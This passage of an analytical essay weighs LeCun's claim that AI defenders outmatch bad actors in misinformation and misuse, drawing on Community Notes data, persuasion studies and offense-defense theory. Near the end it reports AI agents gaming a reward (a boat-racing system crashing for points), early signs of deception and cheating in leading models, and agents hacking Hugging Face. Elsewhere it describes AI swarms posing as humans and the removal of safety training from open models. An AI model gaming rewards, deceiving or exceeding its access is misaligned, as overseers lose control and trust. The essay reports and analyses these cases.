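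*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on the effects of Community Notes. One study found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. A third found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. These reductions are substantial, but a note can't undo the sharing that happened before it appeared.

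Meta published few community notes at first. The company said in September 2025 that contributors had written about 15,000 notes since testing began in April, of which it had published 6%, or around 900. Ending the fact-checking programme may also have left volunteers with less to draw on, since research that Miller and colleagues cite found that community notes on common misinformation topics tend to build on professional fact-checks.

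### AI as a fact-checker

Since September 2025 X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, and this programme is now the best evidence for LeCun's second premise. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, X's parent company, describe the company's own AI writer. It searches the web and X, drafts a note and discards drafts that volunteers are unlikely to approve. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that volunteers approved for display. Its notes received only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, partly because it withdrew weak notes early. By September 2026 the number of approved notes per day, from people and AI together, was 86% higher than before AI writers were introduced.

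The AI mostly added to people's work. Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. The AI also published first on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer proposed a note that stayed up.

AI note-writing is still slow compared with the spread of a viral post. AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, and half the posts on the largest list were already more than three hours old when they reached it. About a quarter of the posts that received a successful human-written note never reached that list. Volunteers approved the company's AI notes on roughly 3,600 posts in four weeks, or about 130 a day, which is few for a platform of X's size.

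An independent field test provides evidence that AI notes are good. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, especially on the right. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. They had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, so the tool helped least with the problem LeCun's slogan is about.

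Ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. Critics also worry about who now writes the notes. The Columbia Journalism Review reported an early count in which eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of the notes visible each day. By March 2026 there were 27 enrolled AI accounts, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, later reported that eight bots were writing half of the helpful notes, and objected that power over the system was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Volunteers can reject bad notes, which answers part of this objection, but they can't approve a note that no system has written.

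Even so, AI now supplies a large part of the corrections that X's users see, which supports the modest reading of LeCun's claim. Unlike his hate speech classifiers, this AI drafts an argument with sources and leaves the verdict to people.

### Conversations that change beliefs

AI can also correct a false belief by talking with the person who holds it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A language model then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims true. In a 2025 follow-up, Esther Boissin and colleagues found that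 such conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

These are large and lasting effects for beliefs that many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. Because the model answered each person's own reasons, it could succeed where a generic warning label would fail. But the participants had agreed to spend several minutes discussing their belief with a model instructed to argue against it. A platform can attach a note to a post without anyone's consent, but a conversation like this needs a willing participant, and the people most committed to a false story may be the least likely to start one.

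## Whether defenders have the advantage

AI could help people correct false stories but help liars even more. LeCun thinks it won't, because defenders have more people and money than attackers, which is his third premise. Whether he is right depends partly on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a technology makes attacking or defending cheaper and more effective, given what each side spends. Attackers with fewer people and less money can still win if attacking is cheap enough.

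LeCun has a good case about social media. Meta can watch every account on Facebook at once, while a propagandist sees only his own accounts and has to guess why some of them stopped reaching people. Meta also decides which posts to recommend, and it can train its systems on each attack it catches. The defenders' models are probably better too. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones, and argues that this lead would give defenders time to prepare for what open models make possible.

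According to Video Highlight's summary of the Munk Debate, a speaker who was almost certainly LeCun granted that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but saw no reason to expect this of AI in general.

### Creating lies and spreading them

Late in the 2023 Senate hearing, Mark Warner worried that AI would let people manipulate elections and markets at almost unlimited volume. LeCun replied that the main problem with misinformation was "not at the creation of misinformation but at the dissemination level", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript. He cited "economic studies" by Arvind Narayanan, though Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton.

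Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made the argument three months earlier in *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media* (2023). They argued that propagandists already had plenty of false material and found it much harder to get people to see and believe it. A thousand fake articles do no harm if nobody reads them. To find readers, a propagandist needs followers, advertisements or a platform's recommendations, and the platform can interfere with all of these.

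Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that a small minority of people consume most misinformation and already have more of it than they can read, so extra supply mostly competes for the same attention. They also doubted that better fakes would matter much, because crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took the opposite view in *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* (2022). He argued that language models cut the cost of producing misinformation almost to zero, and that false output is no drawback for someone who wants to flood the internet with falsehoods. He and LeCun had just clashed over Galactica, a Meta model trained on scientific papers. It wrote fluent scientific articles that were sometimes nonsense. Meta took down the public demo after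 three days, and LeCun complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

Meta withdrew Galactica too soon for it to show whether defenders have the advantage. LeCun is right that a false article does no harm until someone reads it, but creation and dissemination are harder to separate than his answer suggests. A network of fake accounts needs posts, replies and personal histories that look human, which once took a staff to write. Platforms could also catch lazy operators whose accounts repeated the same text, but a language model can word every post differently. Language models therefore make one part of dissemination cheaper, though operators still have to find an audience.

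### Where attackers can get through

The familiar objection that defenders have to stop every attack while attackers need only one success isn't very worrying for everyday disinformation, because one misleading post rarely achieves much and the platform can still remove the account behind it. The objection is stronger when a lie has to work only briefly. A fake recording that appears the night before an election may do its damage before anyone can check it, and a false report about a company may need only a few minutes to move its share price. On markets, Benjamin Jensen told Warner that the answer was to prosecute the culprits, which may deter people within reach of American courts but does less about foreign governments.

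Attackers can also avoid the platforms' defenses. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so a classifier on Meta's servers can't read them. But in 2020 WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a widely shared message to more than one chat at a time, and it reported that such forwarding fell by 70%. That supports LeCun's claim that defenders can control dissemination, but not his claim that they do it with AI. In January 2024 a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice in automated phone calls urging New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. No social media filter could have stopped the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million.

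LeCun defends open models. In a 2025 talk published as *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio credited them with speeding up research, including his own group's safety work, and with spreading power more widely. But he said it was impossible to keep bad actors from using them, since anyone can delete the code that enforces safety conditions or retrain the model to undo its safety training. Jeffrey Ding told the senators that a company that offers its model only through its own servers can set rules for using it and refuse some users.

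LeCun told the same hearing that people had spent thousands of hours trying to make Meta's Llama 2 produce dangerous content before its release, and that outside users kept reporting weaknesses that Meta could then fix. Warner partly agreed. He said ChatGPT's safeguards had failed quickly even though the model was closed, which he saw as an argument for letting more people test models. But a fix to the next version doesn't reach the copies people have already downloaded. In *Meta's Nick Clegg Downplaying AI Election Fears*, Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, reported that LeCun expected open models to help people build tools for recognising fakes. Hammond called this "somewhat self-serving" because open models were part of Meta's business strategy.

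Finally, defenders may have the resources and not use them. Meta reduced its own enforcement in 2025, and Twitter could have prevented most exposure to hate speech in English for a small fraction of its revenue. When LeCun and Bengio argued over AI risk on Facebook in October 2023, Bengio wrote that the world was investing 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in safety and governance. The Peak covered the exchange in *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*. If Bengio's estimate was even roughly right, the good people's total resources greatly overstate what they spend on defense.

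LeCun argues that companies have no incentive to build dangerous machines because, as he told The Hub, "people will not want them". This fits his favourite comparison, the jet engine, since passengers soon abandon an airline whose planes crash. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A person who enjoys a false story about a minority may be happy with the platform that showed it to him. Krueger, an AI researcher commenting on the Munk Debate, made a similar argument about protection from AI catastrophe. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, so economists would expect companies to provide too little.

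### Why greater resources don't settle it

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their spending. They found that in many kinds of conflict this helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. For example, a small army can't cover a long border, so an invader with a few more troops can find a gap. Once the defenders can cover the whole border, further growth on both sides favours them.

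The search for flaws in software can follow the same pattern. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a program has 100 hidden flaws, that each unit of effort gives a 10% chance of finding any particular one, and that defenders always spend three times as much as attackers. Attackers can exploit the flaws that they find and the defenders miss. If the attackers spend n units, they can expect to have 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) × 0.9³ⁿ of these:

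| Attackers' effort | Defenders' effort | Flaws attackers can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | about 7 |
| 3 | 9 | between 10 and 11 |
| 10 | 30 | about 3 |

Although the defenders always outspend the attackers three to one, the danger grows before it shrinks. If AI makes everyone's effort more effective, as more spending would, we can't tell from LeCun's ratio of good people to bad whether harm will increase or decrease. That depends on how close the defenders are to covering everything.

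False stories differ from software flaws in that they never run out, so a platform can't find and fix them all in advance. It can try to cover the routes by which they spread, such as new accounts, advertisements and recommendations, and its superior resources may well be decisive there. But its spending doesn't stop false stories from spreading through private messages or phone calls. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* criticises a similar assumption among people who want to speed up defensive technology, that making defense cheaper is enough to make it dominant.

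The balance may also differ from one danger to the next. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, so it is unlikely to be biased in LeCun's favor. But its *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* suggests that digital signatures could give defenders the advantage against fake media. The group thinks attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity and biology.

### What AI campaigns have achieved so far

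The 2024 elections went better than many people feared. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined, and found no evidence that they changed a result. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined cases from around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. They estimated that making material similar to the deceptive ones without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

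That fits the dissemination argument but doesn't show that platforms have dissemination under control. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok. The problem was the campaign's reach, whatever part AI played in the content.

Limited early harm also proves little about later years. When Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, pointed to how little AI-made political content had appeared, Hammond compared him to officials early in the COVID-19 pandemic who were reassured by low case counts. The comparison is a fair warning, but misinformation needn't grow exponentially as a virus does, and Simon and colleagues give reasons to think demand limits it.

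One Iranian campaign in 2024 seems to have failed because it attracted few readers. In *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (August 2024), OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to write articles for fake news sites and comments for social media. Most of the social media posts it identified received few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign that people were sharing the articles.

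Lower writing costs didn't bring these operators an audience, which supports Narayanan's view over Marcus's. The case is less reassuring about defense, since OpenAI could ban the operators only because they used its service. Nobody could have banned them if they had run an open model on their own computers.

Researchers worry that AI agents could eventually build an audience by posing as ordinary people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) describes fleets of agents that keep lasting identities, join online communities, coordinate with each other and test which messages work. The result could look like a spontaneous consensus. This is a forecast, but part of it is already feasible. In an experiment revealed in 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people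 invite others to change their minds. Their draft paper reported that the AI accounts were three to six times as persuasive as ordinary users. After an outcry over the lack of consent, the researchers decided not to publish it.

AI can also persuade people who know they are talking to an AI, as the experiments on conspiracy beliefs showed. Propagandists could use the same ability to spread false beliefs rather than correct them, but they would first have to get people into the conversation, whereas the participants in those experiments had agreed to take part.

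For now, attention seems to be the bottleneck, as LeCun's answer to Warner implied, but his own forecast gives a reason to doubt that this will last. He told the senators that an AI assistant would one day mediate everyone's use of the digital world, and whoever controlled such an assistant would already have an audience. In *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief* (2024), the journalist Robert Wright wrote that he thought LeCun paid too much attention to language models as stores of knowledge and too little to their power to manipulate, which could make them very good at recruiting for cults and violent groups. But Wright saw that this worry also supports LeCun's case for open models, since a government or company with a monopoly on such persuasion would be frightening too.

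### From moderation to catastrophe

LeCun's step 5 extends the argument from social media to bad actors in general, but failures in moderation are unusually easy to recover from. A hateful post that a platform misses may hurt someone, but the platform can remove it the next day and retrain its classifier. A filter that stopped 95% of hate speech would be a great success. If a defense against engineered pathogens also had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, and 20 groups tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

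Tegmark objected to LeCun's faith in trial and error. According to Video Highlight's summary, he said in his opening statement that gradual refinement may work for less powerful technologies but not for superhuman intelligence, because the damage a technology can do grows with its power. He told The Hub that even an AI that always obeyed its owner would be dangerous, since some owners would resemble the mass shooters who want to kill as many people as they can. Bengio said in a separate interview that once powerful AI was easily accessible, it was "almost certain" that someone would misuse it, through malice or misunderstanding.

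LeCun expected engineers to build advanced AI gradually, testing each version before making a more capable one, and to stop if they couldn't make it safe. His precedent was the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which people abandoned as too dangerous. According to von Wendt's (2023) summary, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun relied on premise 3 to address malicious use. Von Wendt sided with Bengio and Tegmark. Mitchell, LeCun's debating partner, thought an existential threat could plausibly come only from bad actors, but doubted that they could get through society's many layers of protection.

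Bengio noticed a tension in LeCun's position. In a remark quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, he said that if LeCun was proposing solutions to the safety problem, "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". LeCun could reply that an engineer can take a problem seriously and still be confident of solving it. But his confidence would then depend on a safe design that, as he admitted to The Hub, nobody had built, and the record of content moderation doesn't show whether that design would work.

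In *How Rogue AIs May Arise*, Bengio wrote that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AI, it wasn't clear how to prevent others from building dangerous ones. LeCun would presumably reply that the safe systems would hold the dangerous ones in check, but this requires the safe systems to arrive first and defense to be feasible. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio argued that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because the harm could be so large. He also rejected open-sourcing human-level AI as a solution in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but that some leading models had begun to show early signs of deception and cheating.

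Ding's objection at the Senate hearing is simpler and perhaps the most damaging to premise 3. He described an AI that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The programmers had specified the reward badly, and the system learned that it could score more points by crashing the boat than by racing it. Everybody involved was trying to do the right thing, he said, "but you still had these accidents". Having more good people than bad does not protect against dangers that the good people create. LeCun may well be right that the rogue AI incidents of 2026 were preventable, but OpenAI, which is about as well funded as a defender can be, did not prevent its own agents from hacking Hugging Face.

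Warner pointed out that the world punishes the use of poison gas more severely than shooting, even though the victim dies either way, and asked whether AI's capacity for mass deception might justify similar treatment. LeCun's reply about dissemination addressed the deception Warner had in mind, but it doesn't obviously apply to weapons, which can do harm without reaching an audience.

Wright thought LeCun misunderstood his critics. LeCun had tweeted that the only reason people panicked about AI risk was the myth of a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system dooms humanity the minute someone turns it on. Wright listed several disasters that don't require a hard take-off: a terrorist with an engineered disease, an attack on the financial system, the blinding of so many satellites that a nuclear power overreacts, or careless people causing chaos by accident. He was undecided about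 whether governments should restrict open models, and he also worried that even beneficial technology can arrive faster than societies can adapt to it.

The closed models' six-month lead gives defenders ample time to retrain a filter for a new kind of propaganda, but it is much less adequate for developing a vaccine, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it.
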